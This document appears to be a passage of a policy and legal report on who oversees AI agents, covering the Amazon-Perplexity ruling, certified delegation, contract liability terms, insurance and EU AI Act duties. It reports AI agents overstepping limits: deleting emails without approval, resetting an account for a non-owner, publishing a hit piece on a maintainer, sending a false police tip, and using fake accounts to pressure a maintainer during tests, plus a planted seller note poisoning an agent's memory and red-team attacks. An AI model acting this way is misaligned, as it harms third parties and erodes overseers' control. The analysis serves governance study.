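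The Ninth Circuit kept its ruling narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the court wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Tort claims remain possible, and the court notes in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley adds that the result might differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose company's servers contact the website directly. The booking agent contacts websites directly from servers the travel company rents, and the customer's own computer may be switched off, so the travel company could not count on the same defence.

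Under the ruling, if the user is the one entering Amazon's site, she may also be the one breaking its rules. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users, who would be answering for clicks that Perplexity's servers had chosen. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability.

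Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers do. The ruling depended on what the servers do, so this dispute could matter a good deal.

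Amazon had meanwhile blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that both moves rest on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says the agent cannot see passwords. For now, a user's permission may protect the maker of a locally run agent from one kind of claim, but it does not require the website to let the agent in.

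### Certified delegation

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a conditional right that falls between letting websites refuse any agent and letting users bring any agent they like. Websites with full power to refuse can keep out competitors and say it is for security, while an unlimited right for users leaves the website and other people bearing risks that the agent's maker has little reason to reduce.

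A delegation right, as they define it, lets an account holder authorise an automated proxy to use privileges she already has. She can revoke this authorisation at any time. The agent represents her and cannot do anything in the account that she couldn't do herself. The right covers only how she uses the account, so it gives the agent's maker no claim of its own against the website.

In one economic model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before they bargain over the gains. Each party receives its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose all three together create €90 of value. If the platform can veto the other two going ahead without it, and no smaller group can create anything, each party gets €30. If the user and provider have a right to go ahead alone and could create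 €60, they get €40 each and the platform gets €10. The veto lowers the return that the user and provider expect, so they invest less in making the agent work well. But without a veto, the provider spends too little on safety because others bear part of the harm.

Under certified delegation, the platform may not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent meets a set standard. The standard includes explicit authorisation, auditable records, limits on request rates, and minimal use of data. The platform can still shut out an agent that fails to meet it. In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certified delegation loses less value than either absolute rule, but they present the simulations as illustrations, not as estimates of any actual dispute.

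The proposal would be better than a dispute like the one between Amazon and Perplexity, because the agent's maker would have to show what the agent does before demanding access. Certification has limits, however. Drift's customers had authorised it and could revoke it, and Salesforce reviews the security of apps before listing them on its marketplace, but these safeguards did not protect the tokens once an intruder was inside Salesloft. A certificate would have to cover how the supplier stores access rights, and someone would have to renew it as the agent's model and tools change.

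### From the listing to the payment

The booking agent might well have qualified for such a certificate. It had permission to search, save notes and pay below each customer's limit, and it did only those things. Chu points out more generally that an agent can cause harm by combining actions that are each authorised.

| Step | Who could inspect it | Who could correct it | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
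| Search result, 2 March | Listing service; travel company on receipt | Seller or listing service | Listing service, by removing the offer; travel company, by disconnecting the tool |
| Saved note, from 2 March | Travel company; model provider when the note entered a call | Travel company | Travel company |
| Payments, from 30 March | Travel company, including the reason; customer, only the result | Hotel, by agreeing to a refund | Customer, card company or travel company, for future payments |

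Acting at one step did not undo the others. If the listing service had deleted the seller's line on 3 March, the note would have stayed in the travel company's memory and the bad bookings could still have begun on 30 March. A customer who withdrew her card after one bad booking would have protected only herself. Deleting the note would have removed the original cause for everyone, but it would not have refunded anyone or removed any later notes based on it.

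The travel company was the only party that could act at all three steps, and its easiest chance came on 2 March, after the agent read the listing and before it saved the line. The company could have let the agent use text from a listing during that search but required an employee to approve the text before it entered the shared memory. The agent would then have remembered fewer useful facts about hotels, and someone would have had to spend time reviewing the text.

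## Who can notice a misbehaving agent and stop it?

Once the seller's line was in the shared memory, somebody had to notice the bad bookings and stop the agent. The customers, the travel company, the model provider and the businesses behind the tools each had some way to do this, but they saw different things and could act at different speeds.

| Means of intervention | What its holder can see | How fast it works |
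|---|---|---|
| User's approval prompt | The proposed action, as the agent software describes it | Before the action, if a prompt appears |
| Deploying firm's limits in code | Whatever the rule checks, such as the price | Before the action, with nobody watching |
| Deploying firm's off switch | Every session, if the firm keeps logs and reads them | Almost at once after a decision, which may come weeks late |
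| Model provider's monitoring and account suspension | The text of each call, but little of what happens outside it | A classifier can block a reply at once; a suspension has to wait until someone finds a violation |
| Tool provider's refusal | Requests to its own service | Before it carries out the request |

None of these means helped in the booking case. The payments were below the customers' limits, so they didn't trigger a prompt or a block. The model provider was looking for misuse, and the hotels received ordinary bookings from paying guests. The off switch would have worked on any day from 30 March, but the travel company didn't notice the pattern until 27 April.

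### How well do people review an agent's requests?

An approval prompt leaves the decision to the customer, who knows what she wants from the trip, but she can judge only what the prompt contains. A request to pay €1,000 to a hotel in Lisbon gives her little reason to refuse. If the prompt showed that the room was non-refundable, she might reconsider, but she still wouldn't know that the recommendation came from a seller. If she approves the payment without that information, she could easily end up in the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

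Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. A month earlier, it had reported that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently stopped checking each step and instead watched the run as a whole.

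These figures don't show whether users refused the harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A user who approves 93% of the requests refuses 70, which could include all ten harmful ones or none. To find out, researchers would have to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many harmful ones users refuse. There is little evidence of this kind. A law requiring a human to approve an agent's actions achieves little if the human approves nearly everything.

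Agents don't always ask for permission before acting. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic found its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking, and in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to complete a task.

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had a similar problem in February 2026. She had told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it began deleting them anyway. Her inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier text with a summary. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Her approval rule was only an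 instruction to the model. If the software had blocked every deletion until she pressed a button, the agent could not have deleted emails without her approval, even after losing the instruction.

### Stopping is faster than noticing

Companies that use many agents seem to want automatic limits at least as much as human reviewers. In Elsayed and Jones's survey, 80.2% of executives rated safeguards that block an agent when it violates a policy as critical or highly critical. Their interviewees found it hard to oversee every agent, because some companies have thousands, many built by employees without technical training. One interviewee asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Nearly all the interviewees wanted an inventory of agents first, since a company can't switch off an agent it doesn't know about.

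A model provider can act within moments if software detects the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic built this classifier for tests. With its customers, it mainly looks for people who abuse its models, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Suspending the travel company's account would stop the agent for every customer, including those halfway through a sound booking.

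Noticing a problem can take far longer than stopping it. In spring 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and had used it outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of the tip.

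A tool provider can refuse a request before it takes effect, as Amazon did when it blocked Meta's assistant. But it sees only its own part of the task. A hotel that receives a booking through the travel company can't tell that the guest asked for somewhere quieter.

### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people other than an agent's owner can give it instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. Four agents used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change or revoke its permissions.

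In one case, a researcher gave a made-up password to Ash, an agent she did not own, and then asked it to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it proposed resetting the email account, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. The reset wiped the local email setup, which the owner had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the email provider's website.

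An approval prompt protects an owner only if the owner receives it. Ash asked for approval before taking a drastic step, but it asked the person whose request it was carrying out, who had no authority over the account.

A command to shut down can also come from the wrong person. One researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash detected the impersonation because the account ID was still the researcher's. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and complied with instructions to shut down, delete its files and hand over administrative access. Anyone who can pass for the owner can therefore use an off switch that works by messaging the agent. The owner's control of the virtual machine didn't depend on Ash recognising him.

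Owners also found it hard to judge when to step in. A researcher told two agents to keep answering each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that models process). An owner had earlier shut down an agent over what looked like the same problem, then learned that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

The model provider could interrupt an agent mid-reply without explaining why. When researchers asked a Kimi agent about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, or about research on censorship in Chinese models, its answers broke off with "An unknown error occurred". Shapira and colleagues attribute the interruptions to the service run by Moonshot, Kimi's provider. An owner who saw only the error message could not tell whether the provider had refused the topic or its servers had failed.

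After the email reset, the paper asks who was at fault:

- the researcher who asked for the deletion;
- the agent that carried out the reset;
- the owner who had not set up access controls;
- the developers of the agent software, who allowed unrestricted commands;
- the model provider, whose training had left the model open to such pressure.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility in such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". That seems too pessimistic about the email reset. The researcher approved destroying something that wasn't hers, and the owner had given the agent the power to do so. Because the study invited such attacks, neither wronged the other, but in an ordinary office both would bear some responsibility. It is less clear who should have made sure the confirmation went to the owner. The developers could have built that check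 into the agent software, and the owner could have added it, but nobody had assigned the job to either.

The study aimed to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. It gave the agents unusually broad powers in an early, buggy version of OpenClaw. The agents also resisted some attacks, and one refused to forge an email's sender no matter how the researcher framed the request.

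### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

Also in February 2026, an agent on the open internet publicly attacked a stranger, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language. An account called crabby-rathbun had submitted a small improvement to the code, and Shambaugh closed the submission. Matplotlib required a human to be involved in new contributions, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. According to Willison, the agent behind the account, known as MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

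Shambaugh could reject the code and publish his own version of events, but he could not switch off the agent. A few days later, he wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it was still active on GitHub and nobody had claimed it. About a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to him, which it later admitted AI had fabricated. By then, stopping the agent could not have undone all the damage.

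The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human intervention. He said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared, and he apologised. He said he ran the OpenClaw agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to protect his personal data. He had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. He didn't explain why he left it running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh.

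Spreading the work across several providers made it less likely that any one of them would notice a pattern. But the operator controlled the agent software, the memory and the machine, and could have shut everything down at any time. The agent's instructions included the line "Don't stand down". The operator said he didn't know which model had introduced or changed some of the lines, but he could have read the instructions, since the file was on a machine he controlled.

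The operator's responsibility depends on whether he ordered the post. If he did, he is responsible for a deliberate attack; if he simply wasn't watching, he is responsible for failing to oversee the agent. An anonymous statement isn't enough to establish which happened, and Shambaugh could not trace the operator himself. Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether a human ordered the attack, and he is right about the danger, because the agent was willing to carry it out either way and one person could direct a hundred such agents at thousands of people.

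### When one organisation held nearly everything

Anthropic had far more control over its own agents than the travel company had over the booking agent, but some of them acted in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data, and got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

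In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. They then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

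The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic had run the test itself, so it could not blame the delay on another company withholding the logs. The police website's spam filter was the safeguard that kept the tip from investigators, even though the police did not know that an AI model had written it.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests built by a partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two organisations had left the tests connected to the internet. Divided control explains this mistake well, since each organisation could have believed that the other had closed the connection.

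A company can hold every log of an agent's activity and still not know what is in them, because there are too many to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no further cases as severe. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 75 working years.

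The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had similar control over its own test environment. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, it asked models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, which removed one way the developers could intervene.

On 28 July, the Institute's security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the Institute then reviewed 122 runs and found ten in which an agent had taken unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK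 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The project did not accept the code, and the Institute found no real-world harm.

The Institute acknowledged that its test design and settings had enabled the behaviour to some degree, but it also counts alignment failures among the causes (AISI, 2026), meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. The Institute has also worked on the security and monitoring of its tests, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

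Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. According to a summary by PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, Anthropic also thought that clearer limits on targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures, but added that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. A model with this tendency would have it in any runtime, whether one company controlled the parts or six did.

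Anthropic and the Institute could respond more simply because they controlled nearly everything. Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and the Institute stopped enabling internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. The travel company could not turn off internet access, because its agent needs it to find hotels, and only the model provider can retrain the model. But the company could have asked an employee to compare a few bookings each week with what the customers had requested. A check on 6 April might have revealed the problem three weeks before the complaints did.

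## How far can contracts settle who must oversee?

Nobody had promised to make that weekly check. A contract could have required it, and the travel company already has contracts with its model provider, its cloud company and its customers. But a small firm usually accepts large suppliers' standard terms, which leave nearly all the oversight to the firm.

### Who answers for the agent's actions

The most explicit clause is section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. It covers OpenAI's own agent features and makes the user responsible for what those features do on her behalf. She must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and messages. If the agent buys something, she must monitor her accounts and promptly report errors to her bank or payment provider.

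A firm that builds its own agent on a rented model takes on similar duties under the provider's business terms. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, which OpenAI replaced in January 2026. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates Anthropic's terms to June 2025. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a claim.

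| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing output | Customer decides "where human review is appropriate" (D.3) | Customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" (4.3) |
| Activity on the account | Customer responsible (D.5) | Customer responsible, including for its end users (3.2) |
| Suspending service | For attacks, rule violations, legal bars or a material rise in costs (I.3) | For legal reasons, rule violations or security emergencies (8.2) |
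| Audit | No customer audit right in these terms | Copy of an independent security audit, at most once a year (5.2) |
| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property claims (K.1) | Intellectual property claims (13.1) |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its inputs, or about use that breaks the rules (K.2) | Claims about its application or content, or about use that breaks the agreement (13.2) |
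| Liability cap | Fees for the previous 12 months, except for indemnities (L.3) | The same, with further exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct (14.2) |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic specifies how much human review is enough. OpenAI mentioned human review in its *Business terms* (2023), but in the 2025 agreement it dropped the wording and asks the customer only to evaluate whether output is accurate and appropriate. Anthropic's usage policy requires human oversight for certain high-risk uses. According to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*, an update that took effect in September 2025 limited this rule to output that reaches consumers.

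Renting computers or models from a cloud company adds more terms. Clause 2.1 of the customer agreement for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes customers responsible for everything done under their accounts "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", unless AWS's own breach caused the problem. Customers who use AI for consequential decisions must also "implement appropriate human oversight" under another AWS policy. In May 2026, AWS added terms for AgentCore Payments, which lets agents pay sellers through outside wallet companies. Those terms make developers solely responsible for monitoring the transactions, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

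According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, some models on AWS also come with a licence from the company that sells them, so the travel company could accept two sets of terms for one model. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic is not responsible for the cloud platforms that offer its models. A fault between Anthropic's systems and the platform's could therefore leave the customer arguing with both companies.

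People who use a provider's agent directly get even less protection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions" the service takes for them, while warning that these may not "operate as you intended". They cap Anthropic's liability at six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, cap OpenAI's at 12 months' payments or $100. Loyal Agents (2026), a project on the duties agent makers could owe users, reviewed both companies' terms in April, along with those for Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Google's cap was 12 months' fees or $200, and xAI's was the fees paid or $100. All four companies shifted the risk to the user, and paying for a subscription made little difference.

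### Powers that providers need not use

Model providers reserve the right to monitor for problems but seldom promise to do so. Anthropic "may retain and perform safety reviews on" what customers send to and receive from any model it designates a "Covered Model". OpenAI may review outside apps that connect to ChatGPT "but will have no obligation to". If the model provider in the booking case missed the false note, it probably broke no promise to the travel company.

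The power to suspend service works the same way. An agent that books unsuitable rooms with a customer's permission is not attacking anyone's systems or breaking a usage policy, so it doesn't clearly fall under any of the grounds in the table. Anthropic would also owe nothing for bookings lost if it suspended the travel company's account.

Information flows mostly from the customer to the provider. Anthropic's customers must answer reasonable questions about how they use the service, and both companies want customers to report misused accounts promptly. OpenAI (2025) promises in its data processing addendum to report personal data breaches "without undue delay". The customer may also inspect OpenAI's handling of personal data once a year, at its own expense and as far as data protection law requires. Neither right would help the travel company find out that a new model version follows planted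 advice more often, because both cover only personal data. OpenAI's business agreement does require notice of an update that "materially reduces the Services functionality", but this might not cover a model that books more rooms and checks fewer claims.

### €200,000 of losses and a €30,000 cap

Suppose the travel company has to repay its customers the full €200,000, and the model provider was wholly at fault. The travel company paid the provider €30,000 in the past year, and the contract limits the provider's liability to that amount. The travel company must cover the remaining €170,000 itself.

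The cap matters less if the provider was only partly at fault. With a 10% share of the blame, it would owe €20,000, which is below the €30,000 cap. Once its share passes 15%, the cap applies and any further fault adds nothing to what it owes under the contract. A provider that considered only this contract would not spend €50,000 on a safeguard to prevent the €200,000 loss. In practice, it also has its reputation and its other customers to think about.

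Even the €30,000 is uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude indirect losses, and a provider could argue that refunds to the travel company's customers are indirect. Anthropic supplies its service "as is", so the travel company would first have to find a promise that Anthropic had broken. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation, which contains little about any particular hotel. If the fault lay in a feature still in testing, Anthropic's cap would fall to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less, and OpenAI would accept no liability. OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service* also set a flat limit of $1,000 for merchants.

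The indemnities could leave the travel company worse off. Those it receives cover intellectual property claims, such as a claim that a model's output copies somebody's article, but not a wasted hotel payment. Google Cloud describes its own AI indemnities in similar terms. If the 200 customers also sued OpenAI, clause 13.2 of the May 2025 agreement would require the travel company to cover claims related to its application, and the liability cap does not apply to indemnities. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) confirms that this exception was still there in August. Anthropic's equivalent clause covers claims related to the customer's "Inputs", which arguably include a line of text from a seller that the travel company's own software fetched and sent to the model. The travel company could resist to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach of contract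 or violation of law.

In March 2025, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, according to figures from the contract-rating firm TermScout and Stanford University's CodeX centre that the website State of AI reproduces. Only 33% offered an intellectual property indemnity, and 17% warranted that their product would match its documentation. State of AI misstates Anthropic's business cap, so the figures need some caution. Software companies in general write similar terms. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* lists clauses excluding such damages at 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks, or 83%, and many of these platforms do not sell AI.

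### Why firms might still prefer a contract

The parties to a contract know details that no legislator could. The travel company knows that its customers share a memory, and the model provider knows when it will release a new version. They could agree that the travel company will read each new note within a day. The provider could agree to give 30 days' notice of a new model and to preserve prompts when the travel company reports an incident. A separate agreement could require the listing service to screen for text aimed at agents. Each company would then have a job it can do, and the others could demand proof that it had done it.

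Companies can also price risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a €200,000 loss for which the provider would be at fault. Removing the €30,000 cap would shift an expected €1,700 a year to the provider, which could offer full cover for a somewhat higher fee. The travel company might decline because it can check the notes for less, in which case keeping the cap leaves the checking to the party that can do it more cheaply.

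Providers have a good reason to want a limit on their liability. A hotel-booking error affects one firm, but a fault in a widely used model could affect thousands on the same day. If 10,000 customers each lost €200,000, the losses would total €2 billion. A provider usually doesn't know what each customer's agent is for, so it would struggle to estimate such losses in advance.

Contracts change quickly too. AWS's payment terms took effect in May 2026. In October, Google Cloud named "AI Agents" in its restrictions on use, including a ban on using them for high-risk activities (ConductAtlas, *Google Cloud Terms*, 2026). OpenAI's update followed in November. Over the same period, the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). But all three companies' changes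 restricted customers or gave them more responsibilities, and none obliged a provider to oversee anything.

### What a stronger buyer gets

The US government got better terms in the version of OpenAI's agreement that the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, approved on 30 April 2026. This version removes the customer's promise to indemnify OpenAI and no longer lets OpenAI suspend the whole service merely because an agency has broken the rules. The liability cap doesn't apply to fraud, or to death or injury caused by negligence. Some of these differences reflect law as well as bargaining power, because US agencies generally cannot promise open-ended indemnities.

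Even so, the 12-month cap still applies to ordinary losses, and agencies remain "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". If a buyer of that size accepted those two clauses, a travel company that spends €30,000 a year is unlikely to get them changed. It can choose another provider, but the terms are much the same.

The travel company could also use its own terms to make each customer responsible for supervising the booking agent, although she cannot open the shared memory or see the seller's listing as the model received it. Burgess argues that responsibility in a chain of services lies with whoever accepts and uses a service. On his account, an end user who accepts the terms becomes responsible for safe use, and the provider is responsible only for serious bugs. He admits that people often agree "with only half a thought". His account fits a travel company that chose its model and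 wrote its own software, but it doesn't fit the customer, because her agreement can shift the cost of a bad booking to her without giving her any way to prevent one.

The law limits what a company can settle by contract. In the EU, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against her. Terms can also make a claim hardly worth bringing. OpenAI's US consumer terms send most disputes to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, though she can still use a small claims court. If the travel company had an enforceable clause like that, its 200 customers would each have to pursue a €1,000 claim alone.

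A contract normally binds only the parties who agreed to it. Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an agent attacked online, had not accepted any terms from the agent's operator or from the companies whose models it used. Liability caps in their contracts therefore could not limit his claims, but he also had no contractual right to have anyone supervise the agent. The travel company's customers can enforce whatever the company promised them, but their rights against the model provider depend on the law of liability.

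### When the law dictates the clauses

Legislators can leave the details to a contract but require it to cover certain subjects. The EU does this for banks, insurers and other financial firms in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 30 requires a financial firm's contract with a technology supplier to allocate rights and obligations clearly and in writing. The supplier must help when an incident affects its service, at no extra cost or at a price set in advance, and must cooperate with the firm's regulators.

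If the service supports a critical or important function, Article 30(3) requires more:

- precise performance targets, so that the firm can act when the supplier misses them;
- notice of developments that could materially affect the service;
- unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit for the firm and its regulator;
- a transition period, so that the firm can move to another supplier.

A bank that used a rented model for such a function would need far more than a yearly copy of an audit report. If a supplier refused, the bank could reply that the law doesn't let it sign without these clauses. The travel company can't make that argument. The rule makes up for some of a buyer's weakness, but it doesn't set a minimum liability cap, and an audit right is of little use to a bank with nobody who can examine a model.

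Article 25(4) of the AI Act takes a lighter approach. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish components other than general-purpose AI models under a free and open-source licence are exempt. The EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary template terms for these agreements.

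For the recruitment agent built on a rented model, such an agreement could require the model provider to keep prompts long enough for the software company to investigate a complaint. The employer using the agent is not a party to that agreement and would have to negotiate separately. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers, and that disclosure duties do not adequately solve the problem of many hands. They also point out that many agents are not high-risk systems. The travel company's agent normally isn't one, so Article 25(4) would not require its suppliers to make any such agreement.

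### What insurers will cover

The travel company could try to insure the €170,000. It would need professional liability insurance, which covers a client's financial losses from mistakes in a service. An ordinary general liability policy would not suit, because it mainly covers injury and property damage, and the customers lost only money.

Some insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability, which applies to claims arising from any use of AI. Because insurers choose whether to add these exclusions, two travel companies using the same AI agent could have very different cover.

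Others sell insurance specifically for AI. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for AI that performs worse than promised. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI errors. It may pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. That would suit a firm whose rented model gets worse after an update. It would suit the case of the 200 bookings less well, since the model may have performed just as well as before but relied on a false note.

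An insurer that might have to pay claims has a reason to inspect the agent before covering it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with a security standard and independent audits. Before setting a price, an insurer could ask the travel company whether the agent uses one memory for all customers and who reads new notes added to it. If nobody reads them, the insurer could refuse to cover the agent until the company assigned someone to do so.

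## Which oversight duties do regulators place on each party?

Regulators can impose duties on every firm of a certain kind, whereas an insurer's conditions bind only the firms that want its cover. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that supply AI models, companies that supply finished AI systems and organisations that use those systems.

### Three roles in the AI Act

A software company built the recruitment agent on a rented model and sells it to employers. The company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many tasks and go into many products. The software company is the provider of the AI system, and the employer is its deployer. The industry uses these words differently, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, and would often call the software company the deployer.

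One organisation can have several roles. The travel company built and runs its booking agent, so it is both provider and deployer. Its customers have no role, because the Act doesn't treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal purposes.

The table shows the main duties if the system is high-risk, as recruitment agents generally are.

| Stage | Model provider | System provider (software company) | Deployer (employer) |
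|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Document the model and give system providers the information they need to comply | Design the agent so that people can oversee it, and write instructions (Articles 13 and 14) | Assign oversight to competent people (Article 26) |
| During use | For the most advanced models, assess and reduce risks to society at large | Collect and review data on how the agent performs | Follow the instructions, monitor the agent and suspend it if a risk appears |
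| After a serious incident | For the most advanced models, report it to the EU's AI Office | Report it to a national authority and investigate (Article 73) | Tell the provider first, then the authority |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the deployer to implement, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For example, the provider of a hiring agent might show a recruiter why the agent ranked an applicant low, let her reverse the ranking and give her a button that stops the run.

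Under Article 26, the employer must follow the instructions, monitor the agent and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the employer has reason to think the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the software company and the authority. Reed and colleagues regard suspension as an absolute duty, while most other duties only require the employer to take care.

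The Act is less clear about how far the employer must carry out the safeguards that the software company specifies. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it requires providers to specify these safeguards but doesn't require deployers to implement them, and that monitoring under Article 26 is only passive observation. That reading seems too lenient, because Article 26 requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions. It also leaves them free to organise their own resources for the oversight the provider has indicated, which implies that they will carry it out. If the instructions call for a recruiter to check every tenth rejection, the employer could hardly ignore them. But the duty depends heavily on the instructions, so the employer has little to do if the software company specifies few safeguards.

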